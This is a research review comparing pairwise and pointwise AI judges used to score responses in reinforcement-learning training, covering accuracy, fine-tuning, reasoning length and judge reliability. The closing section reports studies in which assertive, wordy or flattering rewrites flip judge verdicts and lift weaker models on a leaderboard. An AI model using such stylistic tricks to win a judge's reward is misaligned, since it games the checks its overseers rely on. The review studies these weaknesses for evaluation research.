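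Asking a judge for scores instead of a verdict also made little difference. Whitehouse and colleagues trained an 8B judge that saw both responses and scored each one, and the response with the higher score won. It reached 59.7% on PPE Correctness, compared with 59.2% for the judge that named a winner directly.

### What more samples do to the gap

Whitehouse and colleagues ran their reasoning judges 32 times on each case, averaging the pointwise judge's scores and combining the pairwise judge's verdicts into one. Averages of 32 scores are rarely equal, so averaging removes most of the pointwise judge's ties.

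They also tested the judges on PPE Preference, a set of about 10,200 response pairs labelled by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two unnamed models. The labels record what people liked, so this test is closer to the tasks that need a judge in training.

| Judge | Correctness, one run | Correctness, 32 runs | Preference, one run | Preference, 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
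| 8B, pairwise | 59.2% | 61.9% | 60.3% | 60.6% |
| 8B, pointwise | 53.8% | 60.7% | 54.9% | 60.1% |
| 70B, pairwise | 72.9% | 73.7% | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| 70B, pointwise | 65.0% | 74.8% | 50.6% | 65.1% |

The single-run columns favour the pairwise format because they count pointwise ties as errors and give the pairwise judge's accuracy with the responses in only one order. On human preferences, the 70B pairwise judge appears to lead by 16 points after one run, but it leads by two after 32 runs. The pointwise judge could evidently tell many of the responses apart, but a single score for each did not show the difference.

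On PPE Correctness, the 32-run results of the two formats differ by about one point, with neither format consistently ahead. The 70B pointwise score, published as 74.8%, may be a misprint, since the published scores for the five subject areas average 77.8%. The 8B judges differed more on individual subjects, with the pairwise judge ahead by five points or more on mathematics and general knowledge and the pointwise judge ahead by six on programming.

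### Newer judges and subjective tasks

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a similar comparison, with GPT-5 judging 7,000 pairs of chat responses. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Ties occurred in 59.8% of pairs when it scored the responses separately and in 3.9% when it compared them directly. With half credit for ties, accuracy was 60.5% pointwise and 80.6% pairwise.

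Most of this 20-point gap comes from pairs that the pointwise judge left undecided. Landesberg counted 3,662 pairs where it gave both responses the same score although the reference label had a winner. The pairwise judge chose a winner in almost all of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could therefore tell these responses apart, and expected scores or repeated runs might have recovered some of that ability in the pointwise format.

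Ties explain only part of the gap. On the pairs the pointwise judge decided, it was right 75.2% of the time. Landesberg's figures imply that the pairwise judge was right on about 85% of those same pairs.

Even so, better verdicts on single pairs did not lead to better choices from a larger group. Landesberg ran a stricter test, tracking the tokens used, in which the judge compared every pair among four responses to pick the best. Pairwise judging did worse than pointwise scoring in this test, both with GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5. Judging a group of rollouts is more like this test than like judging a single pair.

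In a pilot with just 24 prompts, Landesberg had a judge score four responses from a single model, as in a group of rollouts. The judge picked the best response 27.4% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

For fiction, training again made the two formats about equally accurate. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) built *LitBench* from stories posted on a Reddit forum, with 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs. Both stories in a pair answer the same writing prompt, and the one with clearly more upvotes is labeled the winner. To keep upvotes from reflecting exposure time or length, they used only pairs in which the winner was posted later, and balanced the set so that winners were longer than losers as often as they were shorter.

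They trained pointwise judges (Bradley–Terry models) and pairwise judges. The best of each kind reached about 78%, compared with 73% for the best model without this training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as a pairwise judge. The top Bradley–Terry model started from Llama and the top pairwise judge from Qwen, so the comparison is less controlled than in J1. But Bradley–Terry models output continuous scores, so they almost never produce the ties that usually put pointwise judges at a disadvantage.

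The newest judge in these comparisons, Claude Fable 5, did about equally well in both formats on the research proposals in *TASTE*.

Two other 2026 papers favour pairwise judging for a different reason, which is that it separates systems more clearly. *Before the Action* (2026), which tests models on proposing hypotheses, reports that 95% to 98% of rubric scores in scientific domains were 4 or higher on a five-point scale. Direct comparisons spread the same models out much more. Judging by their rank correlations, the two formats put roughly 76% to 91% of pairs of models in the same order, depending on the domain.

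*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) compares 12 systems with a fixed baseline and finds that pairwise verdicts compare them more reliably than rubric scores do. It also finds that showing responses in only one order can add a bias 1.23 times as large as the typical difference under study. These results concern how clearly and repeatably a judge separates systems, not how accurate it is.

### Giving a pointwise judge a standard

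A pointwise judge has no second response to compare with, but it can use a reference answer. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested this with 11 open models that scored responses from 1 to 5. On average, a reference answer raised agreement with human labels from 67.8% to 73.6%. On misleading pairs from LLMBar, agreement rose from 65.0% to 71.7%. A reference answer thus provides some of the benefit of a direct comparison without showing the judge a competing response that is attractive but wrong.

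Pairs can also help even when they are used only in training. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a small judge that decides whether a single response meets a criterion. When the judge was also trained on pairs built from its training examples, its macro-F1, a measure of classification quality that gives each class equal weight, rose from 87.9 to 90.4. In use, it still judged one response at a time.

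AI judges still have difficulty assigning absolute marks, even with a detailed marking scheme. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models mark 224 student answers to high-school mathematics problems, using reference solutions and marking schemes. Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert's exact mark on 38% of answers, GPT-5.2 on 34% and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 26%. A second human marker matched the expert's exact mark on 82% of a sample of 50 answers.

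That is a harsher test than training requires, since a uniformly strict judge does no harm under GRPO. The judges also did better on solutions written by language models, where Gemini 3 Pro matched 68% of marks. Rollouts are also written by models, so this figure is more relevant to training. Mao and colleagues did not test the pairwise format, so their results cannot show whether it would have done better.

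### Small judges

Training calls the judge so often that a small model would save a lot of computation. Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *To Reason or to Fabricate*, argue that small models need the pairwise format. They wanted to reward a policy for working out its answers rather than recalling an answer and inventing a justification. To get examples of invented justifications, they put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. Their judge compares the policy's ordinary reasoning with these hinted examples.

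Three small judges were tested against labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rated each piece of reasoning on several criteria and labeled it good only if it passed all of them.

| Judge | Pointwise, accuracy | Pairwise, AUROC | Pairwise, precision at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.9% | 73.2% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.2% | 78.4% | 84.7% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that weak judges are close to guessing in the pointwise format but remain usable in the pairwise one. However, the columns report different metrics. Pointwise accuracy is the share of examples the judge correctly sorts into good and bad. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen good example ranks above a randomly chosen bad one, and precision at 1 is how often the top-ranked example is good.

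A judge's accuracy and AUROC can differ greatly. Suppose a judge gives every good example a 9 and every bad one an 8, and the pass mark is 7. If half the examples are good, its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing, but its AUROC is 100%, and GRPO would get a perfect ranking from it. The chance-level score also differs between the columns, because guessing gives a precision at 1 equal to the share of good examples, which may be well above 50%.

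The table is therefore good evidence that small pairwise judges can work on this task, but weak evidence that the same models cannot rank responses pointwise. J1 used the same Llama 3.1 8B on other tasks, and the untrained model was slightly more accurate pointwise than pairwise when flips and ties received half credit. Qwen3 4B is the smallest judge in the table, but it is also the newest and by far the best at pointwise judging, so whether a model can judge pointwise does not depend on size alone.

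Some models fail at pointwise scoring by giving every response the same score, which gives no information about which response is better. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 open models on replies to hateful messages. Experts had scored the replies on four qualities. Four of the models, including Llama 3.1 8B and the 104-billion-parameter Command R+, gave every reply a score of 1 in 47 of 48 set-ups. When the same models compared replies directly, most agreed with the experts at least somewhat on coherence.

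Other models did better with pointwise scoring. Alali and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When judging which reply was more coherent, Qwen 2.5 72B reached 0.35 by scoring replies separately and 0.25 by comparing them directly. Across all 12 models and four qualities, the difference between formats was not statistically significant.

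The labeling method may have favored the pointwise judges. The experts scored replies one at a time, and Alali and colleagues derived the pairwise labels from those scores. About half the pairwise labels were ties, so a pairwise judge had to guess whether an expert would have given both replies the same score.

The pairwise judges also agreed with one another far more than with the experts. OLMo 2 32B had an average kappa of 0.39 with the other models but 0.11 with the experts, so using another model's labels as the reference would have overstated its accuracy.

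## How much do fine-tuning and reasoning improve each kind of judge?

Fine-tuning on a stronger model's verdicts greatly improves both pairwise and pointwise judges. Written-out reasoning helps pairwise judges fairly reliably, especially when there is something to check, such as a calculation. It is less certain to help pointwise judges, because it can erase the small differences between scores that policy training depends on.

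### Training judges to imitate a stronger model

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as their gold-standard judge. Its weights are public, so they could record the reasoning behind each verdict. They ran it at its highest reasoning effort and had it pick the most probable token at every step. A large Qwen3 model would also have been a reasonable choice, but it might have biased the results because the judges they planned to train were Qwen3 models too.

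Liu and colleagues took their examples from the preference data behind Tulu 3, an open language model. Each prompt in the data comes with two responses. They used 100,000 prompts with responses from a varied pool of models, and about 164,000 examples remained after filtering. They started from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, which can answer with or without reasoning, so the same model could become either a reasoning or a non-reasoning judge. The reasoning judges had at most 8 billion parameters because they take more compute to train and run.

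A non-reasoning judge read a prompt and a response and learned to predict the score that gpt-oss-120b had given the response. One or two passes through the training data worked best.

A reasoning judge went through two stages. It first learned by distillation, which means that it practised reproducing gpt-oss-120b's reasoning along with the score. Then the judge itself took the place of the policy in a GRPO run, writing eight judgments of each response. For a pointwise judge the reward was:

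reward = (81 − (ŝ − s)²) / 81

Here s is the gold-standard score, ŝ is the judge's score, and 81 is the largest possible squared error on a scale from 0 to 9. A score that is off by one earns 0.99, one that is off by three earns 0.89, and one that is off by nine earns 0. A pairwise judge earned 1 for making the same choice as gpt-oss-120b and 0 for making the other choice. In both formats, an output without a valid verdict earned −1.

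These rewards encourage different answers when a judge is uncertain. If a pointwise judge gives 2 and 8 equal odds of being the right score, guessing either one earns 0.78 on average. Guessing 5 earns 0.89, even though it is certain to be wrong. A pairwise judge has no middle option, so it does best by choosing the response it rates as more likely to win.

This difference probably mattered little here, because the second stage mainly taught formatting. After distillation alone, 5% to 10% of the judges' outputs were unusable, for example because they repeated text endlessly. GRPO reduced the share to below 1%.

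### Pairwise judges: from one error in five to one in twenty

The pairwise judges come from a smaller follow-up experiment that used only Qwen3-8B. The table gives their accuracy and error rates, measured against gpt-oss-120b's choices.

| Pairwise Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, reasoning | Errors, no reasoning | Errors, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 79.8% | 85.0% | 20.2% | 15.0% |
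| After fine-tuning | 90.0% | 94.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% |

Reasoning adds about five points in both rows, but it removes a larger share of the errors after fine-tuning (nearly half) than before (about a quarter). Fine-tuning halves the non-reasoning judge's errors and removes about two thirds of the reasoning judge's.

Fine-tuning is a better choice than reasoning for a developer who can use only one of them. A fine-tuned judge without reasoning makes 10 errors per hundred pairs, while a judge that reasons but is not fine-tuned makes 15. Unlike reasoning, fine-tuning also adds no computation to each verdict.

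If the pairwise test was about as big as the pointwise one, which had 738 examples, the differences are too large to be due to chance, and the final gap of 4.8 points is about 35 pairs. But the two responses in a pair could come from quite different models. Accuracy may well be lower than 94.8% when both come from the same policy, because those pairs are harder to judge.

### Pointwise judges: a bigger jump on a different measure

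For the pointwise judges, Liu and colleagues measured agreement with gpt-oss-120b by Krippendorff's alpha, shown here multiplied by 100.

| Pointwise judge | Training | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | None | 41.7 |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | None | 60.9 |
| 14B, no reasoning | Imitation of scores | 87.8 |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | Imitation of scores | 89.7 |
| 4B, reasoning | GRPO only | 85.1 |
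| 4B, reasoning | Distillation, then GRPO | 85.9 |
| 8B, reasoning | GRPO only | 86.0 |
| 8B, reasoning | Distillation, then GRPO | 89.3 |

Before fine-tuning, the judges generally agreed more closely with gpt-oss-120b when they reasoned, except for the 1.7B model, which often skipped the reasoning even when it was turned on. After fine-tuning, the gap between judging with and without reasoning was much smaller. The 14B judge's agreement without reasoning fell between that of the 4B and 8B judges with reasoning.

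Much of the rise from 41.7 to 87.8 may come from learning how gpt-oss-120b uses the scale, which could explain why it looks so much larger than the pairwise judge's rise from 79.8% to 90.0%. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a paper on evaluating solutions to research-level mathematics, plots the scores that several untrained judges gave on a scale from 1 to 10. The gpt-oss models used most of the range, while the scores from two large Qwen3 models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters, clustered near 10.

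That kind of leniency lowers alpha even when the judge ranks the responses perfectly. Suppose the reference scores are spread evenly from 0 to 6, and a judge adds three points to each. It ranks every pair correctly, yet its alpha is 0.28. Fine-tuning could raise alpha to 1 by teaching the judge to subtract three, but this would not affect a policy trained with GRPO. A pairwise judge has no scale to learn, so its accuracy cannot rise in this way.

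Crowding at the top does damage when it produces ties, so some of the improvement is surely useful, but it is hard to tell how much from alpha alone. Liu and colleagues did not report how often the pointwise judges put two responses to the same prompt in the right order, which is the figure needed to compare them with the pairwise table. For the same reason, the shrinking gap between the two modes is weak evidence that reasoning stops mattering once a pointwise judge has been fine-tuned. Once both versions have learned the scale, the remaining errors may be small in points but still reverse the order of two similar responses.

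Rubrics can also raise agreement. Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write a list of criteria for each prompt and gave the list to the 14B judge. This added 19 points before fine-tuning but only 2 afterwards, presumably because fine-tuning had already taught the judge most of what the rubrics contained.

### How long the judge thinks

To test whether the amount of reasoning matters, Liu and colleagues also ran gpt-oss-120b at low and medium effort, and distilled the reasoning from each effort level into a Qwen3-8B judge. They measured all three judges against the high-effort scores.

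| Reasoning effort | Average tokens of reasoning | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Each step up uses nearly five times as many tokens. The first step removes 30% of the remaining disagreement and the second removes 24%, a slow decline. The gain per token falls much faster, since the first 157 extra tokens raise agreement by six points and the next 781 raise it by only a little over three.

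The low-effort judge was also at a disadvantage because it trained on less data. For the low and medium settings, Liu and colleagues kept only the examples that gpt-oss-120b gave the same score as it had at high effort. This left about 165,000 examples at medium effort but 125,000 at low effort. The missing examples were probably the difficult ones, where brief reasoning had led gpt-oss-120b to a different score.

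This may also explain why the 8B judge, even with 43 tokens of reasoning, agreed less with the gold standard (79.9) than the 14B judge did with none (87.8). The 14B judge is larger, but it also trained on the full set of high-effort scores, including those that a few lines of reasoning would not have produced. A short explanation can lead a judge to a hasty conclusion that it would have avoided by directly imitating a careful judge's scores.

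### Copying the reasoning or only the verdict

The reward for the judges trained with GRPO alone depended only on the final score, so they had to develop their own way of reasoning. Using GRPO alone lowered agreement by less than a point at 4B, too little to mean much on 738 examples, and by more than three points at 8B (86.0 against 89.3). The published figures for the 8B judge with GRPO alone and the medium-effort judge are both 85.99, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

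The advantage of distillation is hard to interpret because gpt-oss-120b supplied both the reasoning and the test labels. A judge that copies its reasoning is likely to copy its biases too, which raises measured agreement without improving the verdicts. Agreement of 89.3 means that the judge predicts gpt-oss-120b well, but it doesn't measure how often gpt-oss-120b is right.

Agreement also doesn't predict how a policy will behave when it is trained with the judge's rewards. The 14B judge with rubrics has slightly higher agreement than the best reasoning judge, but policies trained against the two behaved very differently, as described in a later section.

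### Does reasoning help when the labels come from elsewhere?

Other studies have tested reasoning against labels that did not come from the judge's own teacher. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared small Qwen3 models, without fine-tuning, as pairwise judges on RewardBench. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The non-reasoning judges also received several kinds of help, to test whether a better prompt could replace reasoning. The table shows the 4B model's accuracy in each category and its computation relative to a direct verdict, averaged over the categories.

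| Qwen3 4B, pairwise | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning tasks | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1.0 |
| Seven solved examples in the prompt | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer from a stronger model | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 1.4 |
| Written-out reasoning | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.8 |

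Averaged over the categories, reasoning cuts the error rate by about half, from 21% to 10%. Liu and colleagues found a cut of only a quarter for their untrained 8B judge, probably because the test material was different. Most of the larger gain comes from the reasoning tasks and the Chat Hard category, which has pairs with subtle differences. The judge gains only one point on ordinary chat.

The Safety column is an exception. A good verdict there depends on a policy about which requests a model should refuse, and a judge cannot work out someone else's policy by reasoning. A rubric that states the policy works better than reasoning at both 1.7B and 4B. The 0.6B model benefited from neither. It stayed below 50% on both Safety and Chat Hard with or without reasoning, so reasoning could not make up for its lack of ability.

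Reasoning also made the 4B judge more consistent. Swapping the order of the two responses changed its verdict on 16.6% of pairs without reasoning and 8.7% with it. Feng and colleagues tested the reverse by telling judges that normally explain their verdicts to give only the verdict. Most judges became less consistent on pairs from models of very different ability. Results varied on the harder pairs, where one model had written both answers. Qwen3-30B got 52% worse, while DeepSeek-V3 and a few other strong models held steady or improved slightly.

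The compute figure of 1.8 understates how much reasoning would slow a training run. It counts arithmetic operations, many of which go to reading the prompt and the responses, which the judge must do with or without reasoning. A model reads in parallel but writes one token at a time, so a reasoning judge takes much longer to reply than the operation count suggests.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tested Qwen3 pairwise judges, from 1.7B to 8B parameters, with and without reasoning on three benchmarks. Reasoning again improved accuracy most in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions the gains were small, and sometimes reasoning lowered accuracy.

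Zhang and colleagues then looked at individual cases and found that reasoning helped when the judge had to verify intermediate steps or reconcile several requirements. It changed little when the better answer was obvious. Where it made the judgment worse, the judge had brought in irrelevant considerations. The researchers propose a router, a separate program that decides for each pair whether reasoning is worth the extra tokens, within a fixed limit. To prepare the router for unfamiliar material, they train it with extra weight on the cases where it does worst.

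Reasoning therefore helps most on answers that a program could often check. None of these studies measured its effect on qualities such as the tact of a letter.

### Long reasoning trained on human preferences

Human preferences come closer to that. In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained pairwise judges on HelpSteer2-Preference, a set of about 10,000 response pairs judged by people. They started from Llama 3.1 8B, which does not produce long reasoning by default.

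A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote ten judgments of each pair to provide training data for Llama. The training set used the longest judgment that agreed with the human verdict, on the theory that longer judgments contain more reconsidering and double-checking. About 6,000 pairs had at least one such judgment. Llama was first trained to reproduce these judgments, then trained with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for matching the human verdict and 0 otherwise. A second version had to state how strongly it preferred one response, on a six-step scale, and earned half the reward if it got the direction right but the strength wrong.

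The table compares the simpler version with three other judges that Hong and colleagues trained from the same model on the same pairs. HelpSteer3 is a newer and more varied set of human preferences. RM-Bench tests whether judges notice small errors and ignore style.

| Llama 3.1 8B judge | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, pointwise, no reasoning | 75.6% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 68.3% |
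| Pairwise, short reasoning copied from people | 81.0% | 72.0% | 80.8% | 67.8% |
| Pairwise, short reasoning copied from QwQ | 76.1% | 72.0% | 78.3% | 67.5% |
| Pairwise, long reasoning, distillation only | 74.9% | 71.5% | 85.4% | 75.2% |
| Pairwise, long reasoning, distillation and GRPO | 81.5% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 75.1% |

Long reasoning raises scores on RM-Bench by seven points over short reasoning, with the biggest improvement in mathematics. On HelpSteer3 it raises them by just over one point, and even the Bradley–Terry model is within a point and a half of the best judge. Long reasoning evidently makes a judge much better at finding errors but only slightly better at predicting which response people will like.

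Reasoning at length once worked better than taking a vote over many short judgments. When Hong and colleagues ran the short-reasoning judges sixteen times per pair and took the majority vote, RM-Bench accuracy rose by at most one point. Sixteen short explanations in the human style took about 1,500 tokens in total, close to the 1,800 that the long-reasoning judge used for a single explanation. A version trained on the shortest correct judgments instead of the longest did worse on every benchmark.

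The second training stage, GRPO, helped more here than it did for Liu and colleagues. It raised accuracy by nearly seven points on HelpSteer2, whose pairs resemble the training data, and shortened the reasoning by about a quarter. On RM-Bench it left accuracy unchanged but cut the average reasoning length from about 3,200 tokens to 1,800. Shorter reasoning is useful even without an accuracy gain when a judge has to grade hundreds of thousands of rollouts.

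The comparison does not include a pairwise judge trained to give its verdict directly. All the pairwise judges in the table reason, and the only pointwise judge does not. The results therefore show how long reasoning compares with short reasoning, but they cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the format.

### Why reasoning can hurt a pointwise judge

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested both formats with and without a brief explanation before the verdict. The pointwise judges scored each response from 1 to 9, and the response with the higher expected score won. The pairwise judges picked a winner with the responses in each order, and the final choice used the average of the two sets of probabilities. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

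| Judge | Pointwise, explanation | Pointwise, none | Pairwise, explanation | Pairwise, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7% | 79.3% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.8% | 72.1% | 63.9% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.6% | 75.2% | 69.7% | 48.8% |

With an explanation, the three small models do 7 to 11 points worse as pointwise judges and 5 to 21 points better as pairwise judges. GPT-4o does slightly better without an explanation in both formats, though on MT-Bench it did slightly better with one.

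Wang and colleagues' explanation is that reasoning narrows the spread of the judge's probabilities. Before writing anything, a judge may assign substantial probability to a 7, an 8 and a 9. After it writes "clear and polite, but omits the time", most of the probability falls on one of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of Llama's pointwise scores was 0.101 without reasoning and 0.060 with it. For GPT-4o, it fell from 0.103 to 0.039.

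The two notes in the first section had expected scores of 8.1 and 7.7 but the same most likely score, 8. If the judge first writes an explanation and then puts 99% of its probability on 8 for both notes, the expected scores become almost equal. The judge's slight preference disappears or shrinks to a few hundredths of a point, which may be indistinguishable from noise.

Using only a judge's most likely score discards useful information about its preferences. Without explanations, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs and Llama's on 35%. Among those ties, the expected score picked the right response 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) likewise find that scores computed from a judge's full set of probabilities usually beat the single score it outputs.

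A pairwise judge can lose the spread in its verdicts without changing its choices. If its probability for response A rises from 0.7 to 0.99, it still chooses A, and only the measure of its confidence is lost. The GPT-4o results are consistent with this. Having the model write an explanation cut the spread of its pairwise verdicts from 0.065 to 0.002, but accuracy fell by only two points. Pairwise judging also requires more in a single step than pointwise judging, because the model must assess two responses and compare them, so a small model has more to gain from writing out its reasoning.

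Averaging over several runs can recover some of the lost uncertainty, because some of the variation that used to lie within one set of probabilities now lies between runs. This may be part of the reason the pointwise J1 judges improved so much when Whitehouse and colleagues averaged 32 runs. However, each rollout then needs many long judgments instead of one.

Wang and colleagues used general models from 2024 and a judge model of the same generation, asked for only brief explanations, and tried one prompt for each set-up. They did not train any judge or average over several explanations. Their results are therefore a poor guide to judges like Liu and colleagues', which learned from long reasoning and agreed better with the gold standard the longer they reasoned. However, Liu and colleagues measured that agreement with alpha, which is insensitive to near-ties, so their judges may also have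 lost some of their finer distinctions.

### Training a pointwise judge with pairs

*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* reports that a small pointwise judge improved when it also trained on pairs. The judge checks whether a response meets one fixed criterion, such as being free of invented facts. In ordinary training data for such a judge, responses that pass and responses that fail usually answer different questions and differ in length, topic and style. The judge can learn to rely on any of these differences instead of the criterion.

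To fix this, DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrites the response in each training example so that it should get the opposite label, changing nothing else. DeepSeek-R1 then compares the original with the rewritten version in both orders, and the pair enters the training data only if both verdicts confirm the intended labels. A Qwen3-8B judge trains on a mixture of the single examples and the pairs, writing a short rationale before each verdict.

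| Qwen3-8B, average over six criteria | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74.5 |
| Single examples only | 87.9 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 |
| Two separate judges, parameters averaged | 86.6 |
| Single examples and pairs together | 90.4 |

Training on both pairs and single examples adds 2.5 points over training on single examples alone. The improvement is largest for detecting invented facts, at 4.7 points, while for leaked unsafe content it is within the variation between runs. Training on pairs alone is almost useless, probably because a judge that has only chosen the better of two responses has not learned how good a response must be to pass.

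The fourth row needs some explanation, since earlier work had found that averaging two specialised judges beat training one judge on everything. The paper analyses the difference by approximating each training loss as a parabola. Along a single direction in the space of parameters, joint training settles at:

θ = (w·a·θ₁ + (1 − w)·b·θ₂) / (w·a + (1 − w)·b)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the best settings for the pointwise and pairwise tasks, a and b measure how steeply each loss rises away from its best setting, and w is the share of single examples in the data. If the pairwise task hardly depends on this direction, b is close to 0 and joint training leaves the judge close to θ₁. Averaging the parameters of two judges ignores a and b, so it moves the judge towards θ₂ even in directions that hardly affect the pairwise loss. The loss on near-twin pairs should be steep in the directions that affect judgments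 on the criterion and flat elsewhere, and joint training works better than averaging in that case.

Part of the gain may come from more data, since joint training included thousands of rewritten responses that single-example training did not. The criteria were also narrow yes-or-no questions, so the gain may not carry over to scores for general quality, which have no single feature that a rewrite could flip.

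### How long fine-tuning lasts

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well fine-tuned judges evaluate responses that are better than the ones they were trained on. They trained three models as pairwise judges on answers from older, weaker models, then had them judge answers from newer, stronger ones. Every pair contained one right and one wrong answer from the same model.

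On competition mathematics, position-consistent accuracy was 1 to 6 points lower on the stronger models' answers in all nine combinations of judge and training method. That drop could simply mean that strong models make subtler mistakes, but retraining gives better evidence that the age of the training data matters. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers beat the old judges on those answers in all nine combinations, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

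Unfamiliar questions caused a larger drop in accuracy. Singh and colleagues tested judges on new answers to two kinds of questions, those in the judge's training set and those outside it. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 cases, by as much as 10 points. The drop was generally greatest for the largest model, which has 24 billion parameters.

Both problems arise when a judge supplies the reward. Liu and colleagues deliberately trained their policies on prompts that the judges had not seen, and the policies' responses changed while the judges stayed fixed. Singh and colleagues tested no pointwise judges, so it is unknown whether pairwise or pointwise judges stay accurate for longer.

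Updating an old judge may be enough to keep it useful. When Singh and colleagues continued training their older judges on the stronger models' answers, two of the three came within a point of judges trained from scratch on those answers. The third, based on Llama 3.1 8B, was still about three points behind.

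## Does seeing two responses at once make a judge easier to distract?

Judges are usually easier to distract when they compare two responses than when they score each one alone, at least when the distraction is stylistic, such as a confident tone. The size of the difference is uncertain because coarse scores can hide a pointwise judge's preferences. The evidence comes from researchers who altered responses and showed them to fixed judges, without training a policy.

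### Distracted evaluation

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, call an evaluation distracted when a feature that is irrelevant to the stated criterion changes the verdict. Take a prompt x, a response y and a criterion p. Let y_f be the same response with a distractor feature f added, rewritten so that it meets the criterion exactly as well as before. If R is the judge's score or ranking, the evaluation is distracted when

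R(y | x, p) ≠ R(y_f | x, p)

The three distractor features tested were assertiveness (confident, authoritative phrasing), prolixity (wordy, complicated language) and sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). In one example, a model answered a word problem about bus passengers with 15, but the right answer is 38. The assertive version reads, "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus at the terminal." The answer is still wrong, so a judge that now prefers it is responding to its tone.

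Tripathi and colleagues used four open models from 2024 as judges. They read the verdicts from token probabilities, and none of the models reasoned first. The pairwise judges saw each pair in both orders and could choose either response or a tie. The pointwise judges gave expected scores on a scale from 1 to 7.

In the first test, each judge chose between pairs of MT-Bench responses. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the rejected response to add one distractor feature, and the judge evaluated the pair again. The table shows how often the judge switched to the rewritten response.

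| Judge | Assertive, pointwise | Assertive, pairwise | Prolix, pointwise | Prolix, pairwise | Sycophantic, pointwise | Sycophantic, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.5% | 33.3% | 8.0% | 31.0% | 10.5% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0% | 42.5% | 12.0% | 39.0% | 7.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.0% | 41.0% | 9.0% | 35.5% | 10.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.5% | 25.5% | 8.0% | 35.2% | 10.2% | 36.0% |

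On average, preferences flipped in about 35% of pairwise cases and 9% of pointwise ones. The large judges were no more robust than the small ones overall.

Flips on this scale can change a leaderboard. Tripathi and colleagues ranked the six models behind the MT-Bench responses by Elo rating, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into a single number. They then made the responses of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Under pairwise judging, these were GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B, and all three rose considerably. The pointwise ranking changed less, but it had placed GPT-4, the strongest of the six, among the bottom three, so it was steadier without being more accurate.

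### Robust scores or coarse scores?

For a more controlled test, Tripathi and colleagues adapted 400 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Each prompt has a question and three formatting instructions, such as using a set number of paragraphs or including listed keywords. The judges had to assess only the formatting. GPT-4 wrote responses that followed all three instructions, then restyled them without breaking any, so a judge should call a tie between an original and its restyled version.

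| Share of ties | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 2.4% | 3.2% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| Pointwise | 84.6% | 93.2% | 86.5% | 88.0% |

The pointwise judges look far better here, but a judge that gave every response a 7 would have tied on 100% of pairs. A pairwise judge also has to declare a tie, while a pointwise judge ties whenever its two separate scores match. Expected scores for two different texts almost never match, so Tripathi and colleagues presumably counted ties on rounded or most likely scores.

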